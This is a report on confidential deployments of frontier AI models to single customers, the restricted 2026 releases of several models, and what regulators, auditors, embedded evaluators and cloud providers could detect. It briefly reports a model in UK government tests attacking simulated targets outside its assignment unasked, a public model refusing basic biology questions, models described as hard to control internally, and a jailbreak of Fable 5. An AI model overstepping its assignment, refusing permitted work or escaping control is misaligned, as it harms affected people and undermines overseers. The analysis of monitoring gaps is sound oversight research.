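# Confidential Deployments of Frontier AI Models to Individual Customers, and Who Can See Them

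## What a private deployment is, and what a monitor could know about it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, usually sell access to anyone who will pay. They can also make a confidential bilateral deployment, which means supplying a frontier model to one customer under a contract whose existence, parties, model or terms are not public.

A private deployment matters most when no one else can use the model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from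 public deployment. A paying client may still have access to a model withheld from the public. There is no known documented case of a developer secretly providing such access during a pause, though developers announced many releases to small groups in 2026, so limited release is ordinary business. Secret access during a pause remains a possibility, and the case for or against it rests on how contracts, machines and rules work.

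### Training, inference and the routes to a user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. A frontier model is therefore a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. If its developer holds it back long enough for more capable models to overtake it, it is no longer a frontier model.

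Developers make such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding good outputs. The result is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which whoever holds them can copy and run on suitable machines. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and running it for customers is called external inference. Training and inference are separate activities, so one can stop while the other continues. A training pause halts some or all training of new models but lets the developer keep running the models it already has.

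Deployment means putting a system into operational use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into internal deployment, for the developer's own use, and external deployment, "for private customers or public use". The 2025 edition made the same division, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) drew on it to define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Under these definitions, a model supplied to a single bank is externally deployed, even if few people know about it. Statutes have their own definitions, which may differ.

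A finished model can reach users in five ways. In a public release, anyone who accepts the terms can use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In a limited release, the developer announces that a chosen group has access, sometimes without naming the members. Under a contract with one customer, the developer can use the same API and enable access only for that customer's account. The developer can also install a copy on machines at the customer's premises. In internal deployment, only the developer uses the model.

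The routes differ in who holds the weights. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a set of voluntary checklists from a non-profit, has a category for models that customers reach only through a controlled API, a cloud platform or a proprietary interface. The customer never possesses the model, so the provider can restrict access and monitor usage. The category sets no minimum number of customers, so a model supplied to a single bank over an API fits it. A copy kept in the bank's own building fits badly, because the weights have left the developer's premises and the developer may no longer see what happens to them.

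The choice of category matters even in a voluntary scheme. For restricted access, Partnership on AI asks for outside evaluation, public reporting of test results, monitoring after deployment and periodic transparency reports. Its checklist for closed development contains none of these. A developer that thought of its one customer as a development partner could use the shorter list.

Any of these routes can start from a stock of models that outsiders have never seen. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each held internally for months before release. Its example from August 2025 is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal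 language models, which gave outsiders an idea of how many one developer holds. Much of the delay before release is for testing, which Delaney and Acharya support, but the delay also means that a developer often has an unreleased model it could sell.

### An invented example

The following case is hypothetical, and its parties don't represent real companies. Developer D has finished training model M and put it under a six-month release hold, a decision or rule that a model may not yet be offered to the public. During the hold, D supplies M to bank C for $150 million a year, using 2,000 of D's 500,000 AI chips (0.4%). The contract forbids both sides from talking about it.

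D earns $75 million from C over the six-month hold, at a yearly price of $75,000 for each of the 2,000 chips. An observer who knew D's chip use only to the nearest percentage point, or 5,000 chips, could miss C's 2,000.

### Five secrets and four observers

D's contract involves five facts that someone might want to keep confidential: that the deal exists, who the customer is, which model D supplies, the terms, and how C uses the model. Some of these can easily be disclosed without the others. C could tell its shareholders that it works with D without mentioning M. D could announce that "selected financial institutions" have M, which would reveal the deal and the model but not the customer's name. The price might stay private even if everything else were public, as prices in business contracts usually do.

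A model's name does not establish which version C received, because developers keep several versions of the same underlying system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers use internally and which comply with any request. If C received a version of M with fewer safeguards than the one outside testers examined, the name on the contract would not show the difference. How C uses M may be secret even from D, if D keeps no record of C's requests. Keeping the deployment's existence secret protects the other four secrets, because nobody will demand a copy of a contract they don't know exists.

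Of those who might find out about a private deployment, the public has the least information. For ordinary external deployment, Kwon and Casper list several sources of information that do not depend on the developer's goodwill, such as market entry, user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage. Internal deployment produces none of these. D's arrangement with C is much closer to internal deployment, since there is no launch and every user works for one bank under a duty of silence. But information is slightly more likely to get out than with purely internal use, because a second organisation knows about the arrangement. C has staff who change jobs, a board that approved the spending and, as a bank, its own supervisors.

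A regulator knows only what the law entitles it to and what it thinks to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to begin oversight but can compel that information only through oversight. They note that one proposed US federal law would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to investigate. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, on-site inspectors see monitoring data as it comes in.

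The third observer is someone the developer lets in, who could be a financial auditor or an embedded evaluator. An auditor reads contracts and invoices, so she would have a fair chance of seeing C's $150 million, but she might not know whether M is a new model or last year's. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety evaluator with standing, employee-like access inside a developer. He could tell M from its predecessor in minutes but might never see an invoice.

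The last party is the cloud provider, which owns the machines if D rents them. It knows how many chips are busy and what it charges for them. If D rents the chips in its own name, work for C may look the same from outside as D's own research. If the provider resells the model through its own service, it could know nearly as much as D does.

The table shows what each observer would probably know about D's supply of M to C if neither D nor C disclosed it. The entries are inferences from each observer's position, and nobody has measured them.

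| Secret | Public | Regulator | Auditor or embedded evaluator | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a deal exists | No | If a rule requires a report, or officials ask the right question | Financial auditor probably; evaluator only if customer work is in scope | Sees busy chips, perhaps not for whom |
| Who the customer is | No | If it can demand the contract | Financial auditor probably; evaluator perhaps not | If C holds the account |
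| Which model | No | If it can demand technical records and check them | Evaluator is best placed | If it runs the model service itself |
| The terms | No | If it can demand the contract | Financial auditor, at least for the price | Its own charges |
| What C does with the model | No | From C, or from stored records | From stored records, if in scope | Volume and timing of traffic, seldom content |

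Only the first column is a plain "no". A confidentiality clause governs what the parties may disclose and to whom, so an accountant can routinely read a contract that newspapers never see. Calling a deployment "confidential" is therefore incomplete without saying who it is confidential from.

The same gap can exist between an evaluator and the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by the agency, that can bar evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without its consent. The terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, are somewhat looser. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish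 what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an evaluator heard about C from an employee, this rule would apply, and readers of the report might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

An evaluator working inside the company may still know nothing about its customers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced the first four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers. The list doesn't mention customer contracts,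 but it gives only examples, so the omission proves little by itself. The assignments are better evidence. As thezvi quotes OpenAI, the first assessments concentrate on models "during training and internal use". Apollo has six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. These are sensible things to study, but they would lead an assessor to bank C only by luck.

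The terms of access reduce the chance further. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

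Even if the promise is kept in full, evaluators might not learn about private deployments. Mother Jones quotes METR's standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the codebase and infrastructure access of an employee who studies similar questions. But an employee who studies alignment does not normally read sales contracts. Anthropic's description of its plan comes closer, since evaluators would examine how models are deployed as well as built. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic has yet to settle the standards for access and reporting.

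### Undetected and uncovered

Suppose the six months pass and no monitor (anyone charged with checking what a developer does) has objected to D's contract with C. The monitor may have failed to detect the deployment, or the rules may not cover it, in which case even a monitor who had read the whole contract would have had no breach to report.

Kwon and Casper's study of internal deployment separates the same two problems, calling them "information asymmetries" and "scope ambiguity". They do not discuss private customers, but the distinction applies there too. If D's hold bars it from offering M to the public, the hold does not cover the supply to C, because one bank is not the public. If the hold bars D from running M for anyone outside the company, it does cover the supply, and whether it works depends on detection. Musk's remark about withholding capabilities from "public deployment", read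 literally, describes a hold of the first kind, though he was posting on social media and not drafting a rule.

The wording of real rules will often leave the answer unclear. Kwon and Casper find that exemptions for research and development have vague boundaries, and a private customer could fall under one. D might describe C as a testing partner, and that might be true for the first few weeks.

A drafter can close a gap in coverage by changing a sentence, but detecting a deployment requires access, records and people to read them. Each problem also makes the other harder to fix. A developer has no duty to report what the rules leave out, so an uncovered deployment tends to stay undetected, and if nobody detects a deployment, nobody has to decide whether the rule covers it. If a monitor certifies at the end of the hold that D committed no breach, D may have supplied M to no one, supplied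 it to C without the monitor's knowledge, or supplied it to C with the monitor's knowledge under a rule that didn't mention private customers.

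## Limited releases of 2026: what was announced and what stayed private

In the invented example, only the parties to the contract know that Bank C has the model. In each documented case from 2026, however, the developer announced the restricted model. Most of the customers' names stayed private. Control over who could become a customer changed during the year. Anthropic chose its own customers in April, but by late June US officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

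### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic offered access for defensive security work under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

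Anthropic disclosed much of the rest. It published the price, $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also published a system card describing how it tested the model. Customers could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies were also launch partners, so they both used the model and hosted it for others.

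Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic said the roughly 150 new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, but did not name them. 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among them, which brings the number of publicly named members to 13.

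Anthropic chose organisations as members if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company had worked with the US government for several weeks before the expansion, but did not say in its announcement whether officials saw the list of members.

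For nine weeks, models of this class were available only inside Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, a stronger model, went only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The order of 12 June and the return of Mythos 5

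Three days after that launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

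The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the order to researchers at Amazon who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic answered that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

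The order applied to Glasswing's unnamed members, but the government did not need to know who they were because Anthropic had to cut off their access. Anthropic's compliance was much easier to check for Fable 5, because anyone could try to log in. For Mythos 5, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic or one of its partners to tell them.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to an approved group. Fortune (2026) noted that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline. Published accounts disagree on what kind of organisations were in the group. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Fortune, refers to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". DW described American cybersecurity firms, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* described select government organisations. None of them gives the number of organisations.

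The department withdrew its controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, DW reported, Anthropic had agreed among other things to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with extra guardrails, which passed some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government worked on widening the group, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. As of December 2026, about six months after its launch, Mythos 5 has had no known general release.

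### GPT-5.6 and the approved twenty

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also reached its first customers on 26 June. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy wanted the model to go first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

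About 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI expected to add more the following week. OpenAI had not publicly named any of them, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government, however, had their details.

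Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, Altman had told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Sharing the list would only have told officials who the customers were, while approval would have let them turn a customer away.

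According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and contrasted it with the order to Anthropic. But Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which drew on reporting by The Information. A company might well hesitate to ignore such a warning two weeks after a competitor had to take its best models offline.

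The approved organisations may not all have had the same product. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that a limited number of approved organisations also had access to versions with relaxed safeguards. The public knew the model's name and price ($5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol), but not which customers had the versions with relaxed safeguards.

*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview.

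OpenAI also planned to offer a very fast version of Sol in July, running on machines from the chip company Cerebras. This version was to go only to selected customers at first, for the unrelated reason that OpenAI was still expanding capacity. A developer can therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to serve a few customers first, so such an arrangement doesn't by itself show that the developer is evading a safety rule.

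### Restricted versions: GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

By September developers were restricting access to particular versions of a model, as well as to whole models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

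Google set up its programme, Fairwind, before it had the model. It launched Fairwind on 2 September to give governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms early access to its cyber defence tools (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Fairwind already had more than 650 partners, and Google showed the logos of some. Their main tool at that point was a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

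Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, followed on 30 September. According to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, trusted cyber defenders were to get it first, without its cyber guardrails, and developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later. Fairwind had 650 members four weeks earlier, but fewer organisations may have had Argon. Google's account of its safety work on the model, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), appeared on 13 October.

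Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the most detailed rules of any of these programmes. Under these rules, Google runs background checks on applicants. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, must track which employees use the model, and may not share or resell access. Without a ban on resale, a developer's customer list could be incomplete, because a customer might be reselling access to others.

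A monitor could not tell from the name "Astra" or "Argon" on a contract which safeguards the customer's version has, as with bank C's copy of M. The monitor would have to ask about each customer's configuration.

The table shows what the public, governments and outside evaluators had in each case. "Unclear" means that the announcements and press reports cited here do not settle the point.

| Case | Public | Government | Outside evaluators |
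|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Model, price, purpose; 13 of about 200 names | US government consulted before the June expansion; possession of the full list unclear | Some independent confirmation of the risks; access to the customer list unclear |
| Mythos 5, after 26 June | Model; conflicting descriptions of the customers | US government approved the group | Tests described for Fable 5; coverage of Mythos 5 unclear |
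| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | Model, price, approximate number of customers | Customers' identities and a preview of the model's capabilities | Outside testers attacked the safeguards; access to the customer list unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions, from September | That a small group of testers would have them | UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version; knowledge of the customers unclear | The same UK tests; access to the customer list unclear |
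| Gemini 4 Argon, from 30 September | Programme rules, total membership in early September, some logos | Government agencies are eligible to be customers; knowledge of the others unclear | Unclear |

GPT-5.6 and the returning Mythos 5 are the only releases for which there is good evidence that a government knew who all the approved customers were. Even in those cases, officials knew about the customers the developer had declared, but they couldn't tell from this kind of approval process whether the list was complete.

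### The safety case for a small group

Developers justify limited release mainly as a way to give defenders a head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It wanted the organisations that maintain critical software to find and fix flaws in that software before then. Google's Flynn makes the same argument, describing an "adaptation window" before attackers can exploit new capabilities.

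Releasing a model to a small group also lets a developer test safeguards on real work. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its filters blocked misuse and still let legitimate users do their work. The company had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100) to search automatically for jailbreaks, but it accepted that no evaluation covers every real use.

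There is some evidence that defenders benefited. Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity by June, but it gave no figure for how many they would have found using public models. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it, and Anthropic described checking and patching as the new bottleneck.

It is harder to tell how much the restriction improved safety. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called substantially more effective than any before. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have accepted weaker ones than it had said were needed. Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably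 impossible, but that it could limit the damage by making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and by monitoring use.

None of this requires customers to be anonymous. There are plausible reasons to keep their names from the public. A water company, for example, may not want attackers to know that it has just found hundreds of vulnerabilities in its code. But that is little reason to withhold the name from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

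### Objections to restricting and to vetting

Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI added that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default.

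The complaint has some merit because the process was improvised. According to The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting, officials had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5 before its release and raised no objection to the plan, then forced it offline three days after launch. A developer can hardly prepare for a test without knowing its standards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also warns of regulatory capture, in which an approval process ends up protecting a few established companies. Anthropic still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in statute.

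Government vetting did, however, have an advantage over the alternatives for monitoring private deployments, because officials who approved customers one at a time necessarily learned who they were. With Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the partners, the public record did not show that anyone outside the company had the full list. A rule could give officials this information without letting them choose the customers, by requiring developers to report their customers and allowing a veto only on stated safety grounds.

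Another objection is that outsiders cannot independently check a restricted model. Fable 5 shows what public access can add. Within days of its launch, Amazon's researchers had found a problem that the government considered serious enough to justify taking the model offline. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, then reviewed an analysis of that research and disagreed, telling reporters he had found no risk that other public models didn't share. When Fable 5 returned in July, users quickly complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. For Mythos 5, nearly all such reports would have to come from organisations on the approved list.

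Outsiders can check a restricted model, but they need the developer's permission and a copy of the right version. Independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks of Mythos Preview while it was restricted, according to The Decoder. UK government testers also examined a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked. Outsiders also can't easily repeat each other's work on a restricted model, as Stamos could try to do with a public one.

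In the Fable 5 affair, findings by Amazon's researchers led to the order against Anthropic, even though Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer and was a Glasswing launch partner. A customer with skilled staff may be the best-placed outside check on a restricted model. Bank C would be in the same position if its contract did not forbid it to talk.

### Models that may stay inside

Each of these restrictions was meant to last only until the safeguards were ready or the defenders had caught up. By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that the newest models should ever be released more widely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and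 had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, and whether to train new ones at all.

The report consists of anonymous accounts of a debate and does not mention any customer with secret access. Neither company had announced such a policy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Outsiders could still see some of what the unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

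Mills also describes a middle course that some people favour, in which companies would keep their most capable models internal and let outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises this as an alternative to publicly releasing the models' full capabilities. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), lists limited access for selected users among the options, and stresses that the companies were discussing them and had not decided.

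A private deployment could be much harder to recognise if the developer sells it as a specialised product. For example, a drug company that buys a service for proposing molecules would see a website and a list of chemicals, and might never learn that a withheld frontier model produced the list.

D could go further and have its own staff run the model, sending the drug company only a report. The published proofs reached the public in roughly this way, since outsiders got a result but never used the model. D's arrangement would be an external deployment if deployment means running the model for customers, but arguably only an internal one if it means giving someone access to the system. A monitor who looked for outside user accounts would find none.

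### What announced cases cannot show

None of the reporting on these releases documents a developer secretly supplying a withheld model to a customer. But these releases are known because developers announced them, so they are poor evidence of how many unannounced ones exist.

The public record doesn't show what share of restricted releases developers announce. The five described here would be the total if developers announced every one, but if they announced only one in ten, there would be 50, and nobody outside would have heard of 45 of them.

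The announced cases were also unusually hard to hide. Glasswing had about 200 members, Fairwind had more than 650, and the GPT-5.6 preview involved several government agencies. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of accidentally revealing its arrangement. With 200 customers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 customers it is about 18%, and with one it is 1%. The real chances are unknown and differ between organisations, but a deal with a single customer will usually be much easier to hide than a programme with many customers.

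Developers also had reasons to publicise these programmes. Anthropic wanted other institutions to adopt Glasswing's working practices, and Google was inviting applications to Fairwind. A developer has no such reason to publicise a deployment to a single client that wants it kept private.

Some early access may be public but little noticed. Doolpa (2026), a minor website, reported in April that Google had promised Accenture, BCG, Deloitte and McKinsey access to unreleased Gemini models in exchange for feedback. The report would need confirmation from Google, and it does not show that the firms received the models. If it is right, the access was to be a perk of a partner programme, which few people would think to count as a limited release.

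The lack of a documented secret case is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. If a secret single-customer deal has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, an illustrative figure, then a year without leaks is 99% as likely with one such deal as with none, and should barely change anyone's estimate of whether one exists. Nor is the lack of leaks evidence that such deals are common. Estimating their number would require a sample that doesn't depend on publicity, such as an auditor's random selection from all of a developer's contracts.

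## What contracts and private hosting keep from view

Outsiders almost never see a developer's contracts. A partial exception is OpenAI's agreement, reached on 27 February 2026, to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). OpenAI released some of the wording a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

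### What OpenAI published

The published wording lets the department use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", subject to its operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that the same authorities require a human to approve. Intelligence work that touches private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and several named surveillance laws. On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including tracking them with commercially purchased personal data.

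Most of these limits depend on laws and policies outside the contract. If department policy stopped requiring human control of some weapon, the weapons clause would seem to stop requiring it too. OpenAI disagrees, saying the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The extract gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on autonomous weapons, but has no general clause tying the limits to current laws and policies. The part OpenAI did not publish may have one.

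OpenAI describes the safeguards in its own words and quotes no contract terms for them. It runs the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and has security-cleared staff working with the department. It does not install models on devices in the field or supply models without safety training. According to OpenAI, this set-up lets it "independently verify" that the department stays within the limits. OpenAI also says the department assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement, but the quoted clauses do not include this assurance.

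The extract leaves out the model's name, the price, the length of the contract, the cloud company and how long anyone keeps the prompts. Of the five facts that the parties to a private deployment might want to hide, the deal and the customer are public here, the terms are partly public, and the model and its use are secret. The agreement is therefore a confidential bilateral deployment, even though OpenAI announced it. A monitor could not tell from the extract whether the department had a model under a release hold.

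### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

Some of Anthropic's terms with the same department became public because of a dispute between them. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on a later court opinion. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that a contract worth up to $200 million was at stake.

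In the litigation, Anthropic told an appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical means of control and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in appearing unable to interfere, because the government's case rested on the fear that it might. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version in dispute, after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

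OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gave opposite accounts of classified work for the same customer. OpenAI says it can check how the department uses its models, while Anthropic banned two uses but could not watch for either. OpenAI argued that other developers had relied too much on usage policies. The criticism has merit, because a rule that nobody can check depends on the customer's honesty. However, no outsider has publicly confirmed that OpenAI's checks work, and only its cleared staff could see the results.

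A developer can also learn about its customer's plans without any technical access. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence in court included a claim by Anthropic that a potential Department of War operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic must have heard about the operation, perhaps from someone involved.

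The courts have split on the designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's contract comes from the legal dispute over it. Contracts that become public this way are a poor sample of the rest, because satisfied parties don't file court papers.

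### What classification adds

Ordinary commercial secrecy depends on an agreement between the parties. In the invented example, developer D and bank C could drop their confidentiality clause whenever both wanted to. If one of them broke it, the other could sue. A court or a regulator with the right powers could usually obtain the contract despite the clause.

Classification rests on the authority of the state, so D could not waive it, and an unauthorised disclosure could be a crime. Anyone who wanted to see the material would need a security clearance and an official reason. Most of D's employees and most embedded evaluators would have neither. A financial auditor might see a payment from the government but be unable to check what it was for.

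Classified networks are also usually separate from the public internet, so the usage records that a cloud service normally sends to a developer may never leave those networks. Anthropic's account of its own position is consistent with this. OpenAI's announcement showed that the existence of a deal need not be classified, but an official who acknowledges a contract may still refuse to discuss the model or the work. Some statutes add exemptions for national security.

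### Ordinary business terms

A bank such as C would sign more conventional documents. In *Enterprise Contract Stacks, Confidentiality, and Kovel* (2026), Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI providers owe their users, examined the public business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as of April 2026. A business customer typically accepts a services agreement and a data processing addendum, which sets out how the provider handles personal data. An order form lists what the customer is buying. Healthcare customers may need another agreement for patient data.

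Providers publish their standard agreements, but not the completed order forms, the negotiated amendments or the security terms for particular customers. Loyal Agents had to leave these out of its review. An outsider could therefore read every public document and still not know whether C had bought M. Even someone who obtained C's order form might find only a product code and would need D's internal product list to interpret it.

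Much of this secrecy has a good reason, which is to protect the customer's data. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic says it processes such data only as the customer instructs. Without such protections, a law firm could hardly use these services for confidential matters. The products also give customers records of their own use. Anthropic offers audit logs, for example, and xAI offers some business accounts a 90-day audit trail. C might therefore have a better record than D of how C's staff used M.

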